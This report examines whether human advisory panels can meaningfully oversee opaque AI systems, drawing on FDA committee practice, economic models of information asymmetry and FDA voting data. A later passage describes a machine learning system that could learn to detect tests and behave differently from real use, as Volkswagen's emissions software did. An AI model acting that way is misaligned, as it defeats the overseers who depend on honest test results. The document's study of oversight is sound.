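# Can human advisory panels oversee AI systems they cannot understand?

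## What advisory panels do and what "meaningful oversight" would require

An advisory panel is a group of people from outside an organisation who review its decisions or products and give advice that the organisation need not follow. Some panels are standing bodies whose members serve for years, and others meet once. US regulators have used panels for decades to review drugs and medical devices, and governments and technology companies now set up similar ones for artificial intelligence (AI). The convening body is the agency or company that sets up a panel, asks it questions and receives its advice. The sponsor is the company whose product the panel reviews.

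An advisory panel often has a single day to decide whether a product is safe. A dozen experts with full-time jobs elsewhere work from a file of documents, many of them written by the product's maker. If the product is a painkiller, the file holds clinical trials of a kind they have read many times before. An AI system, by contrast, may be opaque, which means that people can observe its outputs but cannot read off or fully explain the reasons for them. The maker will probably also know things about the system that the panel does not, which economists call information asymmetry. Whether such a panel can oversee the system depends on what panels do in practice and on what counts as oversight.

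### How an FDA advisory committee works

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. Two of its more than 30 advisory committees review opioids, which are strong, addictive painkillers. One covers anaesthetics and painkillers (the analgesics committee, for short) and the other covers drug safety in general. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described both in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

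Each committee has a charter, a document that fixes its subject, size and lifespan. According to FDA's *Advisory Committees*, a guide for consumers, the charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it. Under the charters that GAO read, each opioid committee was to have 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative. FDA renewed the analgesics committee's charter in April 2026 with a core of "at least six" voting members, and consumer representatives may now join only without a vote. The renewal notice, *Advisory Committee; Anesthetic and Analgesic Drug Products Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026), budgets $126,950 a year for the committee, including a quarter of one employee's working time and $8,473 in total payments to members.

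The FDA Commissioner chooses the members, usually after a public call for nominations. They serve for up to four years, at the Commissioner's discretion, and FDA staff check their financial interests before each meeting. The agency may also add temporary voting members for a single meeting, and it relies heavily on them. When the two opioid committees met jointly on 5 May 2025, nine of the 15 voting members were temporary, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2025). The analgesics committee has 11 chartered seats, but the minutes list only four standing members, of whom one attended.

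Members of FDA advisory committees receive the agency's questions and briefing documents in advance. *FDA Advisory Committees*, published in the American Statistical Association's magazine CHANCE, says these documents contain analyses of the data by both the sponsor and FDA staff, with arguments for or against the product. The staff analysis is important because it means the panel does not have to rely on the sponsor's account alone. A panel on AI has an equivalent only if the body that convenes it employs people who can do the same work.

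The May 2025 meeting is an example of how the day is divided. The panel discussed two studies of addiction and overdose among long-term opioid patients, which FDA had required the drugs' makers to conduct. After half an hour of background from FDA, an industry consortium had 90 minutes to present the studies, and agency staff had 70 minutes to present their own interpretation. Panel members had two 15-minute slots for clarifying questions. After lunch, ten members of the public spoke during an hour set aside for them. The schedule left 160 minutes for the panel's own discussion, and the meeting ended about half an hour early.

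Members nonetheless criticised one study's sample for being mostly White, older and English-speaking, and its data for being five to six years old. They called some of the statistical methods outdated. One member thought the overdose estimates were probably too low because some patients had been lost to follow-up. To make these points, members needed to know how studies of this sort go wrong, but not how an opioid produces addiction in a particular patient.

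FDA asked only for discussion that day, but many meetings end in a vote. The best-known opioid vote was in December 2012, on Zohydro, a long-acting form of hydrocodone. During the public comments, parents of people harmed by opioids pleaded with the analgesics committee to reject it, BioWorld reported. The members voted 11 to 2 against approval, with one abstention. According to *US panel opposes pure hydrocodone painkiller* (Perrone, 2012), they accepted that the pill would probably relieve pain but feared that it would worsen the country's epidemic of prescription drug abuse. FDA approved it anyway on 25 October 2013. *Zohydro approval by food and drug administration* (2014), published in the journal *Pain Physician*, examined that decision.

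The FDA was within its rights, because committee advice does not bind it. The agency tells the public that a member's main contribution is to the discussion, not the final vote. Much of the advice it accepts concerns specific aspects of safety or testing rather than approval itself.

### Three reasons a panel may not understand an AI system

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine thinks* (2016), distinguished three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical training in the people examining the system, and opacity inherent in machine learning itself. Each has a different remedy, so a panel that confuses them will ask for the wrong thing.

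Secrecy is the easiest of them to fix, at least in principle. The sponsor knows what data went into the system and what its own tests found, but doesn't share it. A law or contract can require the sponsor to disclose this information, and can bind panel members to confidentiality if trade secrets are at stake. Adding experts to the panel would do little good without disclosure, because they would lack the same information.

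Panel members who lack the necessary training may already have the relevant facts. In that case, the convening body can appoint different people, lend the panel technical staff or give it more time. Further disclosure could even make matters worse by giving members more documents than they can absorb.

Neither remedy removes the opacity of machine learning itself. A machine learning system's behaviour comes from training, in which software uses large amounts of data to adjust a great many numerical settings. No programmer writes the resulting rules. Engineers can inspect every setting and still be unable to say why the system gave a particular answer. Research into how these systems work internally may narrow this gap, but a panel that has to advise this year must rely on evidence about behaviour, such as tests, limited trials and records of past failures. It can also recommend restricting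 use while such evidence is scarce.

Drug advisory panels often evaluate drugs whose workings are not fully understood. They can do this because a controlled trial measures what happens to patients, whether or not anyone knows how the drug works. Oversight by an AI panel would likewise depend heavily on the quality of the available tests, and the panel cannot assume that these are as good as a clinical trial.

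In practice, a panel may fail to understand a model both because nobody fully understands it and because the company withholds information. A sponsor may gain from blurring these two causes. Even if nobody fully understands a model, that is no reason to withhold the results of the company's own safety tests.

### Scoring systems and general-purpose models

Much of the research on human oversight concerns systems that score individual cases. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced one in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, reported in *TechDispatch #2/2025* that officers kept the final decision but often followed the score. Similar tools assess benefit claims or read medical scans.

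A panel can get some grip on such a system even if it is opaque. The task is fixed and so, roughly, is the population. Members can ask how many people in the high-risk group went on to reoffend, and whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups than on others. (The answer is harder to obtain when the score itself changes what happens to people, since nobody sees how a detained suspect would have behaved at liberty.)

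A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot or agent, can do many kinds of task, so no single error rate describes it. Its developers test a selection of uses, and its customers then find others. A panel asked whether such a model is safe must judge how well the test results predict its behavior in situations that nobody has listed. Experience with scoring systems helps explain how people behave when they review a machine, but it is less useful for determining whether the panel has enough evidence to judge the model's safety.

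### Advice, oversight and the checking of single cases

Regulators who call for human oversight often mean an employee who looks at each output and can overrule it, rather than a panel. The EDPS concentrates on this real-time form, on the grounds that a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a hospital example to show how oversight can be divided among different roles. A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, which is real-time oversight. A system designer monitors performance across many patients and retrains the system when it drifts, which the paper calls systemic oversight. A compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold more than one of these roles.

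An advisory panel cannot check individual outputs as a radiologist does, because it meets too rarely. FDA committees, for example, typically meet about twice a year. A panel considers aggregate evidence and whether and how a system should be used, which puts it closest to the systemic role. An employee who checks hundreds of outputs a day is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Panel members have time to debate, but they may never see the system run and depend on what others write about it. Findings from one setting may therefore not apply to the other.

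Advice is also only part of oversight. Gaube and colleagues propose a definition of oversight that requires people to monitor a system and intervene when the risk calls for it. A panel that only advises does some of the monitoring but does not intervene, so it contributes to oversight only when someone with the power to act takes its advice seriously.

### Four tests for meaningful oversight

The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality, but this definition doesn't explain how to achieve that. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions from the purpose of reducing risk. The person in charge needs causal power over the system or its effects, and enough knowledge of the situation to recognize the risk and the action that would reduce it. The person also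 needs self-control, meaning the freedom and attention to choose that action and carry it out, and fitting intentions, meaning a wish to reduce the risk.

The conditions of knowledge, self-control, good intentions and causal power were written for an individual overseer and need some adjustment for a panel. Knowledge becomes two tests, because a panel can lack the documents or lack the ability to understand them. Self-control and good intentions become largely a matter of independence, since members may owe their seats or income to someone with a stake in the answer. Causal power becomes influence on a decision that another body makes. This gives four tests for a panel: access to information, ability to judge it, independence, and effect on the decision.

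The British exams regulator Ofqual failed on two of them in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS reports that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The other two failures in the table are hypothetical.

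| Test | A panel passes if | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | it can obtain the facts that bear on the risk | Ofqual meets statisticians' offer of review with non-disclosure agreements |
| Ability to judge | its members can tell strong evidence of safety from weak | No member notices that the sponsor's safety tests were too easy |
| Independence | members can reach an unwelcome conclusion at no cost to themselves | A company drops the members who criticised its last product |
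| Effect on the decision | its advice can change what the convening body does | Ofqual's advisory group has no say over the use of the algorithm |

An overseer can judge a system without fully understanding how it works. Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, as long as they know enough to achieve the objective. A panel overseeing AI would need to know enough to recognise an unacceptable risk and name something that would reduce it. This is less demanding than explaining the model, but it may still be impossible if the system is opaque.

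Read strictly, the requirement that oversight have an effect would rule out every advisory panel, because none of them makes the decision. The FDA committee had no more formal power over Zohydro than Ofqual's group had over the grades, but its vote was public, so everyone could see that the agency had departed from its advice. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that the approval came as a surprise and quickly drew criticism from patient safety advocates. Such publicity makes a panel harder to ignore, though in this case it was not enough to prevent the approval. A panel clearly fails the requirement when it has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which seems to make a difference but does not. Their example is a setting where, by default, nobody considers the overseer's actions.

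A panel that fails the tests may also do harm. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues warn that human oversight can serve mainly to legitimise imperfect AI systems. The concern applies to panels because the FDA expects its committees to "lend credibility to the product review process". That credibility is useful if the review is sound, but otherwise it leaves the public worse informed than if there had been no panel.

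The evidence on the four tests is uneven. FDA voting records show the agreement rate, which is how often the agency acted as the majority of a panel advised. This rate is relevant to effect, but the agency and panel may also agree because they read the same file. Research on members' financial ties, voting order and question wording is relevant to independence and judgement. The rules on who calls a panel, picks its members and sets its questions affect independence and access. They can leave a panel open to capture, in which its judgement steadily bends towards the interests of those it oversees or those who appoint it.

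Economic theory addresses the access problem directly by modeling what an overseer can learn from a better-informed party with its own interests. Experiments on people who check algorithms, or who judge systems with more information than they have, test the ability to judge, mostly in individuals and small groups. Only the existing panels set up to oversee AI systems provide direct evidence on all four tests at once, and they have not operated for long.

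## What theory predicts when the overseer knows less than the overseen

Economic models of oversight usually have two parties, one with the right to decide and one with the relevant information. An advisory panel fits neither role exactly, since it has no final say and rarely has the best information. The models still help explain when a panel's advice is worth having, although each rests on assumptions that a panel on AI may not meet.

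### Formal and real authority

The right to choose is of little use to someone who cannot tell good options from bad ones. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects. The projects look alike until someone studies them, and at least one would be a disaster. The superior learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. Raising either probability takes more effort.

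If the superior knows the projects, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows them, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well his choice serves her interests. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her study.

The second term covers the cases in which she approves whatever he proposes. She can overrule him, but choosing blindly might lead to the disaster, so her best option is to defer. If she is informed 20% of the time, he is informed 90% of the time, and α is 0.6, she makes the decision herself in 20% of cases and approves his proposal in 72%. In the other 8%, neither is informed and no project goes ahead.

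In a drug review, the FDA has formal authority over approval, but a panel that knows more than the agency may have real authority. The panel in turn depends on whoever wrote its file, so real authority may lie with agency staff or the sponsor even when the agency follows the panel.

The formula assumes that the superior would rather have the subordinate's favourite project than none at all. That is often false for a drug or an AI system, because a harmful product can be much worse than no product. Aghion and Tirole consider this case in a footnote. If the superior can verify the subordinate's evidence, she can withhold approval until the evidence rules out the harmful project. An uninformed overseer therefore keeps some power as long as products are barred until approved. A panel that meets after a product has gone on sale no longer has this power, unless someone is prepared to withdraw the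 product.

When a superior lacks time, real authority shifts towards the better-informed party. Aghion and Tirole give the example of external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. A superior with too many decisions to make is in a similar position, because time spent on one project can't be spent on another. This raises the cost of study in the formula, which lowers E.

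The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how regulated companies can create this kind of overload in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). US agencies must consider the comments that outsiders submit on a proposed rule, and little stops a well-funded company from submitting many long, technical ones. Agency staff struggle to process them all, and public interest groups with small budgets drop out. Wagner calls the resulting influence "information capture". It requires no secrecy or bribery, and every document may be accurate. A panel that reads its file in the evenings after work is easy to overload in the same way.

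The model also predicts when a subordinate will help his superior understand. Let β be the share of his best outcome that he can expect if she makes the decision. He gives her information that makes her study easier only if β exceeds e, the probability that he is informed. A sponsor that knows its product thoroughly has an e close to 1, so it has a lot of real authority to lose. It will volunteer such information only if the panel's preferred decision would suit it almost as well as its own.

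Closer supervision also has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. By the same logic, a sponsor might run fewer safety tests if it expected a panel to use every result against it. Aghion and Tirole point out that this effect is absent from models of plain monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing and more checking improves behaviour. AI safety testing probably involves both situations, since some failures are obvious and the sponsor finds others only if it looks for them.

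### What a panel can learn from an interested sponsor

Aghion and Tirole mostly let the superior accept or reject a proposal, but a panel can also try to learn from what the sponsor tells it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models advice from an informed party that can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk.

Let t be the safety of an AI system on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sponsor knows t. After hearing from the sponsor, the panel recommends a scale of release, a, also between 0 and 1. The panel wants a to equal t, while the sponsor wants a slightly wider release, t + b, where b is the sponsor's bias. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard version, in which the panel's payoff is −(a − t)² and the sponsor's is −(a − t − b)².

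If the panel believed every report, the sponsor would overstate safety by b. The panel would expect this and discount the report, and the sponsor would then overstate further. As a result, the sponsor can credibly report only a rough category, not an exact number. With b = 0.1, it can credibly report only whether a system is below or above 0.3. The panel responds to "low" with a release of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A sponsor whose system is exactly at 0.3 would like a release of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report.

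With a bias of b, the maximum number of categories is the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven categories, a bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the panel learns nothing. The categories also get wider towards the top of the scale. In the example with two categories, "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, so the reassuring report of "high" is less informative than a report of "low".

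Even this limited communication requires sponsors of safe and unsafe systems to want different things. Sobel notes that if every type of sender prefers the same action, all of them will send whatever message produces it, so the receiver can't learn about quality from cheap talk. If a company wants approval whether or not its product is safe, its unsupported assurances should have no effect on a panel that votes yes or no.

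The prospects are much better if the panel can verify what the sponsor shows it. Suppose a safety test can give a score of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90, all equally likely, and the sponsor can hide its score but not forge it. If nobody disclosed, the panel would assume the average, 50, so sponsors with scores of 70 and 90 would disclose them. The panel would then expect an undisclosed score to average 30, so sponsors with 50 would disclose as well, and then those with 30. In the end, only a sponsor with a score of 10 gains nothing by disclosing, so the panel infers that an undisclosed score is 10. Economists call this unravelling.

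Unravelling works only if the overseer knows what to be suspicious about. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a single interested party may be enough to inform a decision maker who thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and understands what the party wants. If the decision maker lacks these qualities, competition between interested parties does not generally solve the problem, although it can when their interests are sufficiently opposed. Members of an AI panel who do not know that a certain kind of test exists cannot draw conclusions when a company leaves it out, and a second company with the same interests may not mention it either.

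Silence is also harder to interpret if the sponsor may have nothing to disclose. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of passing a test, and there is a 60% chance that the sponsor has run it. Silence could mean a bad result (30% of all cases) or no test (40%). The panel should then put the chance that the system would pass at about 29%, rather than the zero that full unravelling would imply. A sponsor with a bad result benefits from this uncertainty and so has a reason to preserve it. A legal duty to run a particular test removes the uncertainty about whether the sponsor has a result.

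Gaps in information can hinder oversight even without a conflict of interest. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, models a human and an AI system that share the same goal but have different private information. The human knows how much she values each outcome, and the AI knows whether its proposed action is harmful. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot has detected a broken shelf bracket that its operator cannot see. A fast retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so the expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she is inclined to let the robot proceed.

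The robot can ask her for a decision at a cost of 100. If she does not treat the question as a warning, she will rely on her prior estimate and tell it to go ahead, because she would intervene only if she already thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%. The robot expects this, so it doesn't ask and brings down the stack. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it as soon as it asks. Tong uses the term "slab" of avoidable harm for the range of cases in which harm occurs because there is no credible warning.

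An operator can also learn from accidents. Tong shows that over repeated rounds the operator eventually becomes suspicious enough to intervene, and does so sooner when each outcome reveals more. A panel that meets twice a year would learn slowly, and other people would be harmed by the accidents it learned from. The model also assumes an AI that shares the human's goals, so its results are optimistic for a sponsor or system with other aims. But its lesson about warnings, that a question is informative only if it is rare, applies more widely. A sponsor that flags 400 minor concerns can lead a panel to overlook the important one, even though the sponsor disclosed it.

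### When the sponsor designs the test

Even an honest sponsor that must report everything has an advantage if it chooses the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses the investigation and a judge who sees its full result. Suppose, using the paper's numbers, that 30% of AI systems are safe, and that a panel knows this and approves a system if the probability that it is safe is at least 50%. The sponsor always wants approval and does not know in advance whether its system is safe.

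Suppose 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and the panel approves a system only if it has at least a 50% chance of being safe. Without a test, the panel rejects every system. With a perfect test, it approves the 30 safe ones. The sponsor does best with a test that all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes then has a 50% chance of being safe, so the panel approves all 60.

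| Test | Approved, out of 100 | Unsafe among those approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Perfect | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Designed by the sponsor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The last column is perhaps the most troubling. With the sponsor's test, the panel decides correctly no more often than it would with no test. The panel knows exactly how the test works and updates its beliefs correctly, so it has not been deceived. The sponsor has designed the test to give just enough information to win approval, and the benefit of the test goes to the sponsor.

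The example also suggests that a bad result on a sponsor's own test is strong evidence that the system is unsafe. Every system that fails in the example is unsafe, because the sponsor would only lose approvals by letting a safe one fail. A good result, however, may be only just good enough to justify approval.

A stricter panel does better. In this example, the sponsor's maximum approval rate is the share of safe systems divided by the probability of safety the panel requires, or 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If the panel requires 90% instead, the rate falls to a third, and only about one in 21 unsafe systems can pass. That threshold makes sense for a panel that considers approving an unsafe system nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one.

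Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sponsor commits to a test before seeing the results and cannot distort or conceal them afterwards. They say drug trials come close to this, because companies must submit the design to the FDA in advance. A company that registers a trial this way cannot hide a bad result, but it can still choose an easy test unless someone else influences the design.

In the model, the panel also knows what share of unsafe systems would pass the test. This may be the hardest thing to find out when a system is opaque. If the true share were three in seven but members believed it was one in ten, they would think a system that passed had an 81% chance of being safe. The real chance would still be 50%. Because this mistake is about the test, a better explanation of the system's internal workings would not necessarily correct it.

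In practice a sponsor can often run further tests in private. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but may then run others and reveal only the results it likes. How much this harms the receiver, here the panel, depends on the choices open to it. If the panel can only approve or reject, private tests need not change the outcome, because a sponsor that has won approval gains nothing from another favourable result.

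If the panel can also recommend a restricted release, secrecy can hurt the sponsor too. Suppose the panel recommends restricted release when the chance that the system is safe is at least one third, and full release when it is above two thirds. A sponsor that has earned a restricted release could run a second test and publish the result only if it is clean, to win full release. Because the panel knows this, when no second result appears it must consider that the sponsor may have run the test and hidden a bad result, and it may withdraw even the restricted approval.

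Dai and colleagues find that the problem disappears if the receiver knows exactly how many extra experiments the sender can run, because the sender can then prove that it is hiding nothing by accounting for all of them. A complete list of the tests a company has run may therefore be as valuable to a panel as the results. In medicine, legal duties alone have not guaranteed full disclosure. Dai and colleagues cite DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), who found that only about 41% of 4,209 clinical trials whose results legally had to be reported met the one-year deadline. They also mention that Merck was slow to publish post-approval trials that had found a link between its painkiller Vioxx and heart problems.

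### What a group adds

The theory so far applies equally to a single overseer. The classic argument for using a group is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. If each member is more likely to be right than wrong on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than any one member. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1.

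For 11 members who are each right 70% of the time, the chance that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 11. Adding up the chances for k = 6 to k = 11 gives about a 92% chance that the majority is right, compared with 70% for a single member.

Both conditions can fail for a panel on AI. If all 11 members take their view from the same briefing, and the briefing is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time. Adding a hundred more members who rely on that briefing would not help. If the members followed the briefing in half of all cases and judged independently in the rest, the majority would be right about 81% of the time. Accuracy falls in a similar way when members copy colleagues who vote before them. Researchers have looked for this kind of herding in FDA votes.

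The theorem works in reverse when members are more often wrong than right, so enlarging the panel makes the majority less accurate. With 11 independent members who are each right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time. Members could easily be this unreliable on a technical question where the intuitive answer is wrong, for example if a test result looks reassuring to anyone who does not know how the sponsor selected the test cases.

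Condorcet also took members' competence as given, but panel members have to work for it. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) reviews models in which self-interested members have to acquire information at their own expense. The temptation to leave the reading to others is considerable, because in the panel of 11 one member's vote decides the outcome only if the other ten split evenly, which happens about 10% of the time. Li and Suen report that apparent inefficiencies, such as excessive caution and delay, can partly make up for such incentive problems, so a panel that seems too slow is not always badly designed.

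### How a novice can choose between experts

Panel members will often hear from two specialists who contradict each other. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman identified five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to decide between them: the arguments the experts make, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

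A novice watching two experts argue cannot check most of their technical premises, but can notice whether one expert answers the other's objections and whether the other rebuts those answers. Goldman accepted this as indirect evidence of expertise, but recognised that a smooth performance may only reflect skill in debate. Experiments in which AI systems debate in front of a less informed judge test the same idea.

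Counting the experts on each side is less helpful than it seems because their views may not be independent, which is much the same problem that a shared briefing creates for the jury theorem. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds nothing to his own opinion, however many of them there are. AI specialists are not disciples, but many have trained in the same places or worked for the same few companies, so a panel should find out how they reached their views before counting them.

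Track records are the most promising of the five. Goldman pointed out that a novice who doesn't know how astronomers predict an eclipse can still check whether it occurs at the predicted time. A panel could likewise ask the sponsor's engineers and their critics to predict in writing how a model will behave in a particular trial, then compare the predictions with the outcome. The method is weakest for rare disasters, because nobody has a track record of predicting events that have not yet happened.

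Bodies that convene panels have the same problem when they choose the members. If an agency without AI expertise relies on the industry's assessment of who is competent, the sponsor's friends may look like the best candidates.

### Whether trial evidence can replace understanding

The models so far concern what a panel knows about a system, and much of that knowledge is not about how the system works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argued that where theory is incomplete, the ability to explain a result can matter less than the ability to produce it and verify its accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.

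Medicine provides another reason to distrust explanations. In the late 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats because they reasonably believed this would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died more often than those on a placebo. A panel that asked only for a plausible mechanism would have approved both drugs. A convincing account of an AI system's reasoning could be similarly misleading, and a good trial of the system would be a better guide.

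The argument is strong, but London attached the condition that regulators limit machine learning systems to specific tasks for which someone has verified their accuracy and reliability. A tool that reads one type of scan can meet this condition, and a reoffending score like the one used in Durham more or less can too. For general-purpose AI models, the comparison with drugs has problems with the tests, the product and how the product behaves when tested.

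Trial evidence supports conclusions only about cases like those in the trial. If a random sample of n uses produces no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 3,000 tests without a failure would support the conclusion that the rate is below roughly one in 1,000. Even at that rate, a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day. The calculation also requires a random sample of real uses, which nobody can draw before customers have invented those uses. Some users will also deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail, so even a large sample of ordinary requests would understate the risk.

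An AI system can change after a panel reviews it, whereas a drug like aspirin stays chemically the same. Companies update their models, and customers connect them to new tools and databases. Each change can alter the system's behaviour, so the panel may have no evidence about the current version. It could ask for new tests after every significant change, but only if the sponsor reports the changes and somebody has decided which ones are significant.

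Unlike a drug, software can detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their full emissions controls only when their software detected a laboratory test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a machine learning system could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it, if tests differ from real use in a way it can detect. More tests of the same kind would then make a panel more confident without making it better informed. Monitoring after release and tests that closely imitate real use would help.

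When one of these conditions fails, a panel has to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones. Knowledge of how the system works could justify this, much as chemistry lets a doctor predict that two drugs will interact before anyone has tested them together. A panel without that knowledge can still recommend a narrower use for which the available tests are adequate. How often it can do so depends on whether the sponsor is willing to sell a general-purpose product for a limited purpose, and whether anyone can hold customers to the limit.

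## Voting records: how often the agency follows its panel

The FDA publishes the result of each vote in its committee meeting minutes, so researchers can compare each panel's advice with the agency's decision. The agreement rate is the main evidence on whether panels affect decisions, but it is easy to misread.

### What the FDA did after 298 votes

In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected the minutes of 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. At 82 of them, members discussed matters such as trial design without voting on any regulatory action. At the others, committees voted 219 times on approving a new drug, 59 times on a new use for a drug already on sale, 28 times on a safety measure such as a label warning, and eight times on withdrawing an accelerated approval,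 which the FDA grants on early evidence while trials continue.

The researchers set aside ties, votes that a later panel vote had replaced, and outcomes they could not classify. By 30 November 2022, the FDA had acted in line with 262 (88%) of the remaining 298 votes. The rate was almost the same for new drugs, new uses and safety measures. It was lowest in 2014, at 73%, but no single year or committee accounted for most of the disagreements.

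The FDA followed its panels much more often when they supported a new drug than when they opposed one, a difference the average does not show. It approved 142 of the 147 drugs that panels supported and 20 of the 60 they opposed. Those 20 include Zohydro, listed under its chemical name, hydrocodone bitartrate. The five drugs never approved despite a favourable vote include volanesorsen, which a panel supported by only 12 votes to 8.

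Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Part of this gap is not due to the vote, because drugs with weak evidence would have taken longer anyway. But a panel that contributes to such a delay has some effect even if the agency eventually approves the drug. A 700-day wait would effectively ban an AI model that its developer plans to replace within a year.

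New evidence may have appeared during those waits, so a late approval does not necessarily mean the agency overruled its panel. The FDA held a second panel vote on only eight new drugs, six of which had lost the first vote. All eight won the second vote, and the FDA approved them.

A simple count of approvals after unfavourable votes would group two cancer drugs together, although the FDA followed its panel's advice on only one. A panel advised the agency to defer a decision on a new use of pembrolizumab until trial results came in, and the agency waited for the results before approving it. Another panel advised the FDA to delay approval of selinexor until a trial had finished, but the agency approved it before then.

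The counts also leave out the conditions placed on approval. The voting questions often did not name a specific use, so Daval and colleagues could not check systematically whether the FDA had approved a new drug for the use the panel had in mind. An agency that approves a drug for fewer patients than the sponsor wanted may be acting on its panel's main concern. Leaving out conditions would be a serious gap in any similar record for general-purpose AI models, because much of a panel's useful advice is likely to concern restrictions.

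### Why the agency looks strict in one study and lenient in another

An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), found a lower agreement rate of 78% across 376 votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA also seemed more cautious in that study, since it was stricter than its panel in three quarters of the disagreements. In the later study, the FDA approved the drug against the panel's advice in 20 of the 25 disagreements over new drugs.

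Most of the conflict probably comes from how long after the vote the researchers checked the FDA's decision. Zhang and colleagues looked only at the first year, so if the agency asked a sponsor for another trial and approved the drug two years later, they counted the case as a refusal. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the FDA had been stricter than the panel on 48 new products, 29 of which later won approval.

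Waiting has the opposite effect on products that a panel opposed. These count as agreements at first, because the FDA has not approved them, and each later approval turns an agreement into a disagreement. Daval and colleagues counted the new-drug votes both early and later, so their data show this change directly.

| New-drug votes, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | On 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
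| Panel in favour, FDA had not approved | 22 of 149 | 5 of 147 |
| Panel against, FDA had approved | 8 of 66 | 20 of 60 |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 88% |

After one year, the FDA had been stricter than its panels 22 times and more lenient eight times. By November 2022, it had been stricter five times and more lenient 20 times. The agreement rate barely changed because the rise in more lenient decisions largely offset the fall in stricter ones.

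The three-quarters figure also exaggerates the FDA's strictness because panels vote in favour more often than against, which gives the agency more opportunities to be stricter than to be more lenient. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reported similar rates for the two kinds of vote, with the FDA stricter after 23% of favourable recommendations and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones.

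The samples also differ. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices, while Daval and colleagues covered only drugs. Zhang and colleagues' sample also began in 2008, two years before the other. Almost half of their cases in which the FDA was stricter than its panel fell in those two years, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*.

The two studies differ particularly widely on safety votes. In the earlier study, the FDA departed from its panel on 13 of 27 safety votes, and in 12 of those cases it had not taken a recommended safety action within a year. In the later study, it departed from its panel on only three of 26, again by not acting. The later study's longer follow-up may explain some of the difference, because a label change can take more than a year.

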